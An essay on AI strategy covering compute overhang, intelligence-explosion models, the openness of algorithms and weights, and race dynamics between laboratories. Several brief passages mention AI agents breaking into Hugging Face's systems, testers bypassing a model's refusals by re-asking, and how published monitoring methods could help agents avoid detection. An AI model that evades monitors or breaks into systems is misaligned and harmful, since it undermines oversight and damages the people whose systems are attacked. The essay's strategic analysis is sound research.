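| 20 years | 10 | 1,024 | $1 million |

An early discovery lets people watch the number of copies that $1 billion buys grow from one to a thousand over 20 years, whereas after a late discovery the thousand copies arrive together. An early discovery also limits who could run a copy at first, because only a few companies and governments could spend $1 billion on one, while many thousands of organisations could spend $1 million.

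The example also shows a tension in the argument. If a tenfold increase in human researchers does little for AI research, it isn't obvious why a thousand AI researchers would do much more. For takeoff to be sudden, the extra hardware probably has to make the AIs faster or smarter as well as more numerous. Anna Salamon's (2011) restatement of the argument puts speed first. Biological minds run at a fixed rate, but software can think faster on faster hardware. An AI that ran a thousand times faster than a person could do ten years of step-by-step reasoning in under four days, though it would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

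### What Sandberg proposed

Sandberg concluded that anyone who thinks a late, sudden takeoff is likely should try to remove the software limits on AI now, while hardware is still scarce. He admitted that this was presumably very hard, since otherwise somebody would have done it already.

Sandberg's main alternative was brain emulation, scanning a brain in enough detail to simulate it on a computer. He expected this to depend more on hardware and scanning technology than on rare insights, so people could speed it up by working harder on scanning and the related neuroscience. He also thought emulations would be easier than AI to keep docile. But if the neuroscience stalled, hardware would build up in the meantime, just as it would for AI. Emulation research might also give AI researchers the insight they lacked. Sandberg thought this would be a relatively good outcome, because AI would then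 arrive while hardware still limited it.

He also mentioned slowing Moore's law, but asked who would want to do that. Society could instead prepare institutions for a late breakthrough, for example by limiting arms races. He doubted that anyone would maintain expensive protections for decades against something that looked unlikely.

### Two AI developers who agreed

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, made a similar recommendation for a different reason. The last of their nine ways is to develop advanced AGI "sooner not later". They reasoned that turning the same ideas into a working system took longer in 2012 than it would ten years later, because computers, programming languages and general-purpose algorithms keep improving. They thought slow tools give people time to revise both their designs and their ethical theories at each stage. If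 serious work starts only when the tools are fast, they argued, developers who care little about ethics can rush ahead by brute force.

Their advice assumed that AGI research was moving slowly, and they wrote that practical work was in no danger of outpacing ethical theory at the time. The advice also served their own interests, since they were building an open-source AGI system called OpenCog and gave this argument as a reason for doing so.

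OpenAI made the best-known version of the argument in 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond* by its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman called for a gradual transition that gives people and institutions time to adapt and to pass regulations. He considered four possibilities, in which AGI comes soon or late and takeoff is slow or fast. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that many at OpenAI thought an early arrival with a slow takeoff was the safest of the four. He expected an early arrival to make coordination easier and to leave less of a "compute overhang", which would probably make takeoff slower.

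A company can try to bring AGI forward, but it can't choose a slow takeoff. A late arrival with an equally slow takeoff would presumably be at least as safe, since it would leave more time to prepare. So the case for speed depends on early arrival making a slow takeoff more likely. The point about coordination is plausible to the extent that few companies can afford to compete at first and more can later. One reader of the forum post replied that ChatGPT had greatly sped up the race between companies, so OpenAI had brought AGI closer while making coordination harder. Another pointed out that OpenAI had delayed GPT-4's release partly to avoid speeding up the race.

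### Several meanings of "overhang"

People use "overhang" for several different quantities, and finding algorithms sooner does not affect them all in the same way.

| What "overhang" measures | What finding algorithms sooner does to it |
|---|---|
| Hardware that could run copies of the first human-level AI | Shrinks it, unless faster progress also leads people to build more chips |
| How much bigger the largest training run could quickly become | Depends on how much of the world's computing power the leading laboratories already use |
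| Hardware that becomes free when training ends | Changes it little, because any AI that is expensive to train leaves such hardware behind |
| How much better the algorithms could still get on existing hardware | Shrinks it if people make the easy improvements before human-level AI arrives |

A commenter on the forum post pointed out that the phrase "ten years away" causes similar confusion. AGI might be ten years away because researchers need ten years of steady work, or because everyone stops for ten years and then builds it quickly. Steady work that uses all the chips researchers can get may leave little spare hardware at the end, while a pause in AI research could leave a great deal if chip production continues.

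Hardware used for training is a problem for the 2010 argument even if its defenders reply that the argument needs only the table's first meaning. If training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, the hardware that trained the first human-level AI can run many copies as soon as training ends. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who oppose building superhuman AI with current methods, raise this problem in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book.

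Some invented figures show how large this effect could be. Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Producing a token takes roughly a third as much computation as training on one, so in another 90 days the same chips could in principle produce 45 trillion tokens, or nearly 6 million a second. That is enough to run about 58,000 copies at 100 tokens a second each. Chips are less efficient at producing text than at training, but even a tenfold loss would leave almost 6,000 copies. So an early arrival need not mean a single copy, as Sandberg's account suggests.

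A longer wait could still turn thousands of copies into millions. The copies also matter less if a slightly weaker AI came first, because a company already running 6,000 copies of an almost human-level AI gains much less from switching to human-level AI than a company that had no AI copies before.

### AI progress pays for more chips

In the 2010 argument, hardware improves at its own pace while AI researchers look for algorithms. That was reasonable when AI used a tiny share of the world's chips, but progress in AI has since led people to build far more AI chips. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, Nvidia's AI-related sales grew more than fourfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the biggest cloud companies have quadrupled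 their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4.

Speeding up AI could therefore increase the overhang. Suppose that without any impressive AI products, the stock of computing power doubles every two years and somebody finds the algorithm for human-level AI after 20 years. The stock is then 1,024 times its starting size. Now suppose faster research produces impressive products early and investors respond by buying chips. The stock grows 2.5-fold a year, which is how fast the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If human-level AI arrives after eight years instead of 20, the stock is about 1,500 times its starting size, roughly 50% more than in the slower case.

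A defender of speed could reply that these chips are already in use. Epoch AI found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than supply, and the price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026. A company that built the first human-level AI would have to outbid other users to get more chips.

The heavy use of chips helps only a little, because owners can quickly switch a chip to different software. If a chip earns more by running an AI researcher than by choosing which videos to show people, its owner has good reason to switch it. The heavy use does show that the world is already getting experience with AI at scale. In Sandberg's dangerous case, by contrast, the breakthrough comes after decades of disappointment and surprises nearly everyone.

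Because chip production affects the argument, critics have also accused OpenAI of hypocrisy. In early 2024 the press reported that Altman was trying to raise trillions of dollars for chip manufacturing. A commenter on the forum post asked why someone worried about a compute overhang would speed up chip production. Yudkowsky and Soares call Altman's argument an excuse for rushing ahead and say the rush to build computing hardware showed it was hollow.

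The charge of inconsistency against Altman seems fair. On OpenAI's own reasoning, an early takeoff would be slow because computing power is scarce, and more chips would ease that shortage. Altman's defenders could say that if each new chip goes straight into running AI, developers can find faults as they go and no idle stock builds up, but the shortage would still ease. The inconsistency is evidence about OpenAI's motives, but it doesn't affect the strength of Shulman and Sandberg's argument, which Altman used.

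### Lost time to prepare

Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea that building smarter and smarter AIs as fast as possible would teach people how to make AI safe. Developers grow modern AIs through training rather than designing them piece by piece, and nobody is close to knowing how to grow one that reliably cares about what its developers intend. Yudkowsky and Soares think that building more such AIs sooner doesn't solve this problem, and that safety research has to proceed step by step.

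The 2010 argument is vulnerable here because of its own explanation for why algorithms come slowly. If a thousand people working for ten years achieve more than ten thousand working for one, in safety as well as capabilities, then safety researchers need time more than they need colleagues. Bringing human-level AI forward by five years would take five years from them, and extra money would not make up for the loss.

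Those who favour speed can reply with Ord's point about nearsightedness, that researchers can better see what would help once they have a powerful AI to study. Altman wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. On this view, giving up time before takeoff can be worth it to get more time during takeoff.

Suppose that faster work on algorithms brings human-level AI 12 months closer but makes takeoff 6 months longer. This makes the transition safer only if a month during takeoff is more useful for safety than two months beforehand. That might be true for testing the behavior of new models. It is less likely to be true for training researchers or negotiating a treaty, which take years whether they happen before or during takeoff. If faster work lengthens takeoff by only one month, that month would have to be more useful than twelve months of preparation.

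OpenAI's view has changed. In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), its chief scientist, Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers agree on safety standards. He thought that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He saw defense against other AIs, for example by securing computer systems, as the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly, and did not mention the compute overhang.

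### A sudden takeoff without new hardware

Sandberg expected an early takeoff to be gradual because further progress would require more hardware. But Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI systems could become dramatically more capable on existing chips through better network designs, training methods and data. If so, takeoff could be sudden even if human-level AI came early and used nearly every chip available.

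Whether software progress would accelerate depends on the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In the simplest model, AI does all the research, the amount of hardware stays fixed, and the rate of research rises in proportion to software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes two months and *r* is 2, the next two take 1.4 months and one month. If *r* is 0.7, they take 2.7 and 3.6 months, so progress slows down. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, estimates of *r* are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1.

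In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a more detailed model to estimate how large the burst of progress would be once AI had taken over AI research completely. They gave about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of progress at recent rates into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Their estimates depend mainly on how much AI speeds up research at first, how large the returns to research are, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. All three assumptions are largely judgement. AI is already speeding up AI research somewhat, as METR's November 2026 estimate for Anthropic indicates, but people still do part of that research.

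The main objection is that research needs computing power as well as thought, because researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. As the easy ideas run out, each new one takes more experiments. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson, examines this objection with a standard formula from economics. If *K* is computing power, *L* is research labour and *Y* is the speed of software progress, then:

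Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on computing power, which Davidson sets at one half, and ρ measures how easily labour can replace it. If ρ is below zero, progress has a top speed, however much labour is added. With today's computing power and speed both set to 1, the top speed is 2^(−1/ρ).

| ρ | Top speed of software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
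| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No limit |

Epoch AI pointed to an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4. At that value, software progress could reach at most six times today's speed, so a software intelligence explosion would soon stop accelerating.

Davidson doubts that figures from manufacturing apply to AI research. They mostly come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while an explosion would multiply research labour by many thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as a company's best.

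He also argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic may answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter. Davidson replies that software progress did not slow down over the past decade, even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell because training runs grew much faster than the supply of AI chips.

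He concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, a shortage of computing power makes little difference early in the explosion but could matter a lot later. He put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%. His definition is demanding because it requires software to improve, within a year and without new hardware, as much as if training runs had grown 100,000-fold.

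Better data has not settled whether labour can readily replace computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examined the question using the records of four AI companies. Labour could readily replace computing power in one version of the analysis, but not in another that allowed for the growing size of the leading models. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the experts' disagreement mainly to a lack of strong evidence.

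If good algorithms are found early, scarce hardware is a less reliable brake than Shulman and Sandberg assumed. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that needs a significant fraction of the world's computing power but is smart enough to discover much better algorithms and chip designs. Soon there could be a thousand AIs that think thousands of times faster than people. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is plenty of room for such gains, because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses about as much power as a large light bulb.

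Defenders of early discovery can reply in two ways. First, if computing power does limit research, halving the number of chips also halves the top speed in Davidson's formula. People who doubt that software alone could cause an explosion therefore have the most reason to agree with Shulman and Sandberg that takeoff would be gentler with fewer chips. Second, human researchers who improve algorithms before human-level AI arrives leave fewer easy gains for AI to make quickly.

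Takeoff could be uncomfortably fast even without a jump. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an earlier model of Davidson's in which progress is continuous. In that model, AI goes from 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

### How much of the argument is left

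The danger in the 2010 argument was that an AI breakthrough could suddenly take over a world full of computers that had nothing to do with AI. By late 2025, AI was already using almost all of some parts of the chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced chip packaging that year. They took only about 12% of the most advanced processor chips, and the rest went into products such as phones and computers. But a phone chip lacks the memory and connections that large AI models need, so AI companies couldn't easily take over the remaining 88%.

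A single laboratory has more room to expand within the existing stock of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied laboratories together probably used less than half. If OpenAI had suddenly gained the use of all of it, it would have had seven to ten times as much as before, which is a large increase but far smaller than a thousandfold.

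Waiting may even help by this measure. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two leading companies start with 20% of the world's AI computing power, and their share grows by a third each year, reaching about 80% after five years. Taking over everyone else's chips would increase their computing power fivefold at the start, but by only a quarter five years later. Any further growth would depend on how fast factories made new chips, which is the condition Shulman and Sandberg associated with a gradual takeoff. However, there would be many more chips by then, so human-level AI could still run in more copies.

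The best algorithms may also be impossible to find long before the hardware exists. Pachocki observes that major advances in algorithms tend to go along with access to computing power. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient in small training runs but 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger, so someone with only small computers could have underestimated it badly.

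The argument is therefore weak for anyone who expects bigger versions of today's systems to reach human level within a few years. Laboratories are already buying chips as fast as they can, so bringing human-level AI forward would leave less time for safety work without removing much of an overhang.

The argument for finding good algorithms early is stronger for someone who thinks that today's methods will stall and that human-level AI needs an undiscovered algorithm, which might run on far less hardware. If the stock of AI computing power keeps tripling every year, finding that algorithm in 2030 instead of 2028 would mean nine times as much hardware to run it on. But the stock at the end of 2025 was already equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, so even a discovery in 2028 could lead to a very sudden takeoff. Whether researchers should look for such an algorithm and whether they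 should publish it are separate questions.

Sandberg's argument now supports slowing the growth in chips, the option he thought nobody would want, more directly than it supports speeding up work on algorithms. A stock of chips that triples every year grows to 81 times its size in four years, while one that doubles every year grows to 16 times its size. Finding the insight about a year and a half sooner would reduce the available hardware by as much as that slowdown, but it would also give safety researchers a year and a half less to work.

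## Should research on algorithms be open?

Publishing a better learning algorithm lets other people use it and check the work, but it also gives the algorithm to every competitor, including careless ones. A laboratory can be open about some things and secretive about others.

| What a laboratory publishes | What outsiders can then do |
|---|---|
| Scientific results | Understand a method and try to rebuild it |
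| Source code | Run the method, if they have enough chips and data |
| Model weights | Run and modify the finished model without paying to train it |
| Safety techniques | Make their own models safer |
| Capabilities | See what the laboratory's models can do, and prepare |
| Goals and plans | Judge what the laboratory is aiming for, and object |

The first three are technical, and the AI safety researcher Krakovna (2016) argued in *Clopen AI* for treating each differently. She thought papers and data were less dangerous to share than code, because it is hard to reproduce a neural network from a description. She also suggested publishing the part of a program that sets its objective, but not the part that pursues it, so that the public could check the objective without being able to run the system. Both ideas apply less well now, because AI agents can write much of the code that a paper leaves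 out, and a language model's aims come from its training, so there is no short objective for the public to read.

Releasing a model's weights is a special case because it gives people the model's abilities but not the method that produced them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. People who download such a model can use and modify it, but they can't retrain it from scratch.

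### Does openness speed up progress?

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was the first academic study of the question as far as he knew. By openness he mostly meant releasing code and promptly publishing algorithms and scientific ideas. In the short term this spreads existing techniques, since copying software costs almost nothing, but he expected the effect to be small because so much was already public.

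Over a longer period, openness may also lead companies to spend less on research, because a company earns less from an idea it can't keep to itself. But companies still have reasons to invest. Copying an idea takes time, so its inventor gets a head start. A company may also own something that the idea makes more valuable, as when a mining company invents a technique that works on its own ore. Letting researchers publish helps a company hire the best young ones, who want publications to build their reputations. Openness also saves laboratories from repeating one another's work and from fighting over patents.

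Bostrom couldn't say which effects would be stronger if a law or professional norm pushed every developer towards openness. He thought that one laboratory becoming more open would probably speed up progress, especially in theoretical work, because it wouldn't change most other companies' incentives. He wasn't certain of this, and he cites an economic model in which a philanthropist's free research drives out so much commercial research that growth slows.

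He thought faster progress would probably be good in the short and medium term. He cited the 1.2 million people who die on the roads each year, many of whom self-driving cars might save. He also considered autonomous weapons, surveillance and lost jobs, but expected the gains to outweigh these harms, as they had with earlier kinds of automation.

For the long term, he asked instead how openness would affect two problems: getting very advanced AI to do what its designers intend, and getting the people who control it to use it for the common good. He gave the speed of progress little weight here because he expected slightly more openness to change the arrival date only modestly. An earlier arrival would benefit people alive today, almost 1% of whom die each year, and might prevent disasters from other causes, but it would leave less time for safety research. Safety researchers already publish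 most of their work, so a general move to openness would speed them up less than it would speed up other AI researchers.

### Competition near the end

Bostrom was more worried about how openness affects competition just before advanced AI arrives. If all laboratories share their algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the leader.

A close race makes it harder to take precautions that delay an AI or slow it down. Suppose a laboratory needs six more months of safety work once its AI is otherwise finished. If a rival is three months behind, the laboratory will lose its lead by doing the work. Similarly, if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, a laboratory with a long lead could accept that for a while, but one in a close race probably couldn't. Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least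 one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

Openness also makes it less likely that one company ends up with all the power, which was one of Elon Musk's stated reasons for helping to found OpenAI. Bostrom saw the attraction, but worried about a world with many independent powers and no way to coordinate them. If advanced technology makes attack much easier than defence, for example by making harmful microbes simple to engineer, each additional power adds another possible attacker. He also didn't think that having many AIs would keep any one of them in check, because they may all have the same flaw if they come from the same public code.

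When computing power is scarce, shared algorithms favour whoever has the most chips, usually a large company or a government, but they favour small groups when chips are plentiful and only one insight is missing. Bostrom gives a simple formula for this. Suppose a lone researcher has a 1% chance of finding each idea in a given period, and a group of 50 has about a 40% chance. If building the AI takes three ideas and everyone works in secret, the group is about 60,000 times as likely as the lone researcher to find all three. If two of the ideas are already public, the group is only about 40 times as likely to succeed, which is slightly less than its advantage in numbers. So openness matters most to small groups when human-level AI needs a new idea that would run on existing hardware, which is also the case where finding algorithms early looked most attractive.

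He also saw safety benefits in openness. Developers can fool themselves more easily about whether an AI is safe than about whether it works, because an AI that doesn't work fails visibly. Outside critics should therefore help safety research more than capabilities research. They may also care more about the public good than people inside the company do.

These considerations led him to different answers for different kinds of openness. He thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good, as long as it didn't reveal too much else. He also favoured openness about goals and governance, because a competitor that expects to share in the benefits has less reason to cut corners. Openness about capabilities would help governments and the public prepare, though it might also intensify the race. He gave no single answer on algorithms and code, because the benefits of openness come earlier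 than the main danger.

His condition about not revealing too much can be hard to meet. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 study of security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned them into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. A published fix shows an attacker where the fault is. In the same way, a detailed account of how a laboratory catches misbehaving AI agents could help someone build agents that avoid being caught.

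### A small model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) express the worry about competition as a mathematical model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for weak capability by taking less care. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

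A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, capability matters a lot compared with what a team can gain by taking fewer safety precautions. Each team picks the level of safety that is best for it, given the levels the other teams pick.

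Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and µ = 2, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Each then has a 50% chance of winning. If one team starts from full safety and cuts it by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. The cut also adds one point of risk in the half of cases where that team wins, or half a point overall. These effects cancel, so neither team has a reason to take less than full care, and there is no risk of disaster.

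With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time. The same cut now loses a team a fifth of a point and still gains it half a point. The teams keep cutting until a win is worth so little that gain and loss balance again, at *s* = µ/(*en*) = 0.4, where the risk of disaster is 60%.

Knowing about rivals' capabilities adds danger even with two teams. Suppose each team can see the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could win by choosing just under 0.2. That would give it almost a 20% chance of success, whereas it gets nothing if the leader wins. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3, where the other team could win only by taking no precautions. If each team knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak teams, which gamble because they are unlikely to win otherwise.

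Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | µ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Sharing algorithms would probably bring in more teams (second row) and shrink the differences in capability between them (third row). But Armstrong and colleagues mention sharing discoveries as a way to build trust, which would lower enmity (fourth row). When every team knows all the capabilities, the risk for a given number of teams depends only on µ/*e*, so halving enmity exactly cancels out halving µ. In this model, sharing algorithms avoids raising the risk only if it reduces enmity at least as much as it narrows the gap between teams, and by more if it also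 attracts new teams.

The percentages aren't forecasts, because real laboratories adjust their precautions many times and some would refuse to gamble. In one case, when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, more teams can lower the risk, because the winner of a larger race is less likely to be a weak team that gambled. Still, the model helps explain why Bostrom was unsure about openness on capabilities. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to the safest case, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which route would work, but companies today can look up their rivals' test scores.

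### The case for open development

Goertzel and Pitt, who were building an open-source system, compared open and closed projects in their 2012 paper. They distrusted any small group that claimed to know what was best for everyone. They also thought that public code gets far more criticism than private code, and that outsiders can find flaws in a design only if they can see it. They considered secrecy a weak protection because the group's leaders might turn bad, an outside power might take over by force, or a member might leave with the secrets.

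Goertzel and Pitt accepted that terrorists could copy an open project. But plenty of dangerous knowledge is already public, and terrorist groups have made little use of it. They thought this was because the people who join such groups can rarely turn published research into working technology. They admitted that nobody could say how strong this protection was. Capable AI may well weaken it by supplying the skill these groups lack.

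In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), Goertzel argues that if human-level AI can run on ordinary computers, no government can restrict access to it, so the choice is between different kinds of open development. His team is developing Hyperon, which combines neural networks with logical reasoning and evolutionary search, and he wants it to run on a worldwide network of such computers with no single owner. He expects that people will be able to read Hyperon's reasoning and that many independent observers will spot trouble early. Anyone could copy the code, but he expects a copy to fall behind because it would lack the network's shared knowledge and many contributors.

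Goertzel's argument does not extend to releasing the weights of today's models, which he thinks is dangerous because anyone can download a model and train away its safeguards. He also admits that his plan has weak points. An AI a tenth as capable as the whole network might be able to design a biological weapon. A state might rebuild the network's advantages for itself, and wealthy participants might take over its governance. The plan also depends on Hyperon overtaking large language models, which he expects but which hadn't happened when he wrote.

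Defenders of open weights can point to existing benefits. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several. Users can run an open-weight model privately and adapt it, its maker can't withdraw it, and some safety research is possible only with access to the weights. Open-weight models have also helped defend against cyberattacks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the AI platform Hugging Face used one when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week, which is faster than hospitals can change theirs.

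The critics' best point is that nobody can undo a release. A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse, ban users and repair safeguards. Once people have copies of the weights, it can do none of this. Safeguards built into the model don't help much. AISI's testers got past the occasional refusals of one leading open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, just by asking again.

### How long secrets last

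Secrecy has drawbacks, so it is worthwhile only if it holds competitors back. At present it seems to delay them by months rather than years. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the gap at 93 days as of 3 December, but at 177 days for the best American open-weight model.

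The gap is probably wider than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers train their models with the public tests in mind. AISI put the lag in hacking at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025, and Barry gave a similar figure in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Laboratories also have stronger models that they haven't released. Even so, the six months of extra safety work in Bostrom's example would use up most or all of a typical lead over models that anyone can download, and other closed laboratories are even closer behind.

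Publishing an algorithm gives away less than publishing a model's weights. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that such gains let newcomers afford what only the leaders could before. But the leaders can also do more with their much larger budgets, so they stay ahead and are the first to encounter dangerous capabilities. People who download weights, by contrast, avoid the cost of training altogether.

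The effect of publishing an algorithm therefore depends on who publishes it. The leading laboratory gives up part of its lead if it publishes its best algorithm, but if a university publishes one, the laboratory with the most chips may gain the most and widen its lead.

Companies can also copy unpublished abilities through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation and call it the core of their strategy. The agencies estimate that the companies have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and they describe a grey market of resellers who hide where the requests come from.

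That last claim may be too strong. In November, Reuters quoted two people familiar with Chinese developers as calling distillation one factor among several. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but they came out in August and September of that year. This discrepancy is a reason to be careful with the advisory's details, though it doesn't disprove the main accusation.

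If NSA, CISA and FBI are even partly right, a laboratory that keeps its papers, code and weights secret still reveals something about its model with every answer it sells. The agencies advise American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they learn and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. A laboratory could protect itself better by not selling access to its best model, but it would lose the income, and outsiders could no longer test the model.

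Laboratories now hold back some results they would once have published. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in November 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be true, but because of the redactions, outsiders can't fully check a finding that has moved prominent forecasts.

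Anthropic and OpenAI were more careful about what they disclosed in early December 2026, when they announced in a joint statement that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the American government first, named no algorithms, and kept their methods secret. The announcement gives people a reason to switch to newer standards without showing anyone how to carry out an attack, though attackers can learn from it that there are weaknesses to find.

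### How the arrival date changes the answer

Bostrom thought the best policy on publishing algorithms might depend on when advanced AI arrives. If it is far off, anything a laboratory publishes now would have spread by then anyway, so publishing it does little to make the final race closer. The laboratory could publish freely at first and become secretive later.

Suppose competitors would discover, copy or steal a new algorithm within two years even if nobody published it. Publishing it in December 2026 then helps them in the final race only if human-level AI arrives before the end of 2028. The chance of that is less than 20% on Ord's odds and at least 35–65% on the AI Futures Project's, since the latter range covers only the period before 2028. If secrets last six months, publishing matters to the final race only if human-level AI arrives by the middle of 2027. This calculation does not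 count the effect of other researchers building on the published algorithm, which may bring the arrival date closer.

The same reasoning favors openness for safety techniques. Suppose other laboratories would need two years to work out a good method for monitoring AI agents on their own. If human-level AI arrives in 2050, keeping the method secret does them little harm, because they will have had it for two decades. If it arrives in 2028, they may not have the method in time to use it. Sharing safety techniques therefore becomes more important as the date approaches, even as sharing algorithms becomes more dangerous.

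A laboratory that is unsure when human-level AI will arrive can still publish a withheld result later, but it can't undo publication. That favours withholding any result that would help competitors a great deal. However, Bostrom points out that if a laboratory is free to stop sharing later, its openness now isn't a convincing promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. He suggests that developers could make that promise convincing by owning shares in one another or running joint projects.

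Publishing most research on algorithms is still a sensible default for someone who expects human-level AI around 2050. Someone who thinks 2028 is likely should want the leading laboratories to keep their best training methods and weights secret but publish their safety techniques and their models' capabilities. In the race model, it is dangerous for teams to know one another's capabilities, but the leading companies already know roughly where their rivals stand. They would learn little from fuller published test results, from which governments and the public would learn a great deal.

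## Can safety research be sped up without bringing arrival closer?

A laboratory that publishes its safety techniques but keeps its training methods secret is trying to help safety research more than capabilities research. Writers on AI call this differential progress. Speeding up both kinds of research equally may gain nothing, because what matters is how far safety research has got when human-level AI arrives.

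Suppose human-level AI needs another 100 units of capabilities research, and safety research continues until it arrives.

| | Capabilities research a year | Safety research a year | Years to arrival | Safety research done by arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 10 units | 5 units | 10 | 50 units |
| Both twice as fast | 20 units | 10 units | 5 | 50 units |

In the second row, safety researchers work twice as fast for half as long, so they get the same amount done by arrival. That amount is 100 times the safety rate divided by the capabilities rate, so it changes only if the ratio between the rates changes. If capabilities research doubled its speed and safety research sped up by only 50%, arrival would come after five years, with 37.5 units of safety research done instead of 50. The world would be less prepared even though safety researchers were getting more done each year.

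Doubling both rates leaves less time for anything that takes a fixed number of years, such as negotiating a treaty, but it also means fewer years of background risk.

### Why slower progress might help safety

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that speeding everything up would do harm. FAI stands for "friendly AI", an AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way as it improves itself. Yudkowsky still thought economic growth was good as a first approximation, but he expected the future to depend mainly on whether somebody built a friendly AI before somebody else built an unfriendly one.

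He thought friendly AI would take more mathematics and more insights that build on one another, so it would have more of what Ord calls serial depth. Separate teams could each work on a different piece of an unfriendly AI, and its developers would gain more from computing power. Economic growth pays for more researchers and computers, so he thought it would help the builders of unfriendly AI more.

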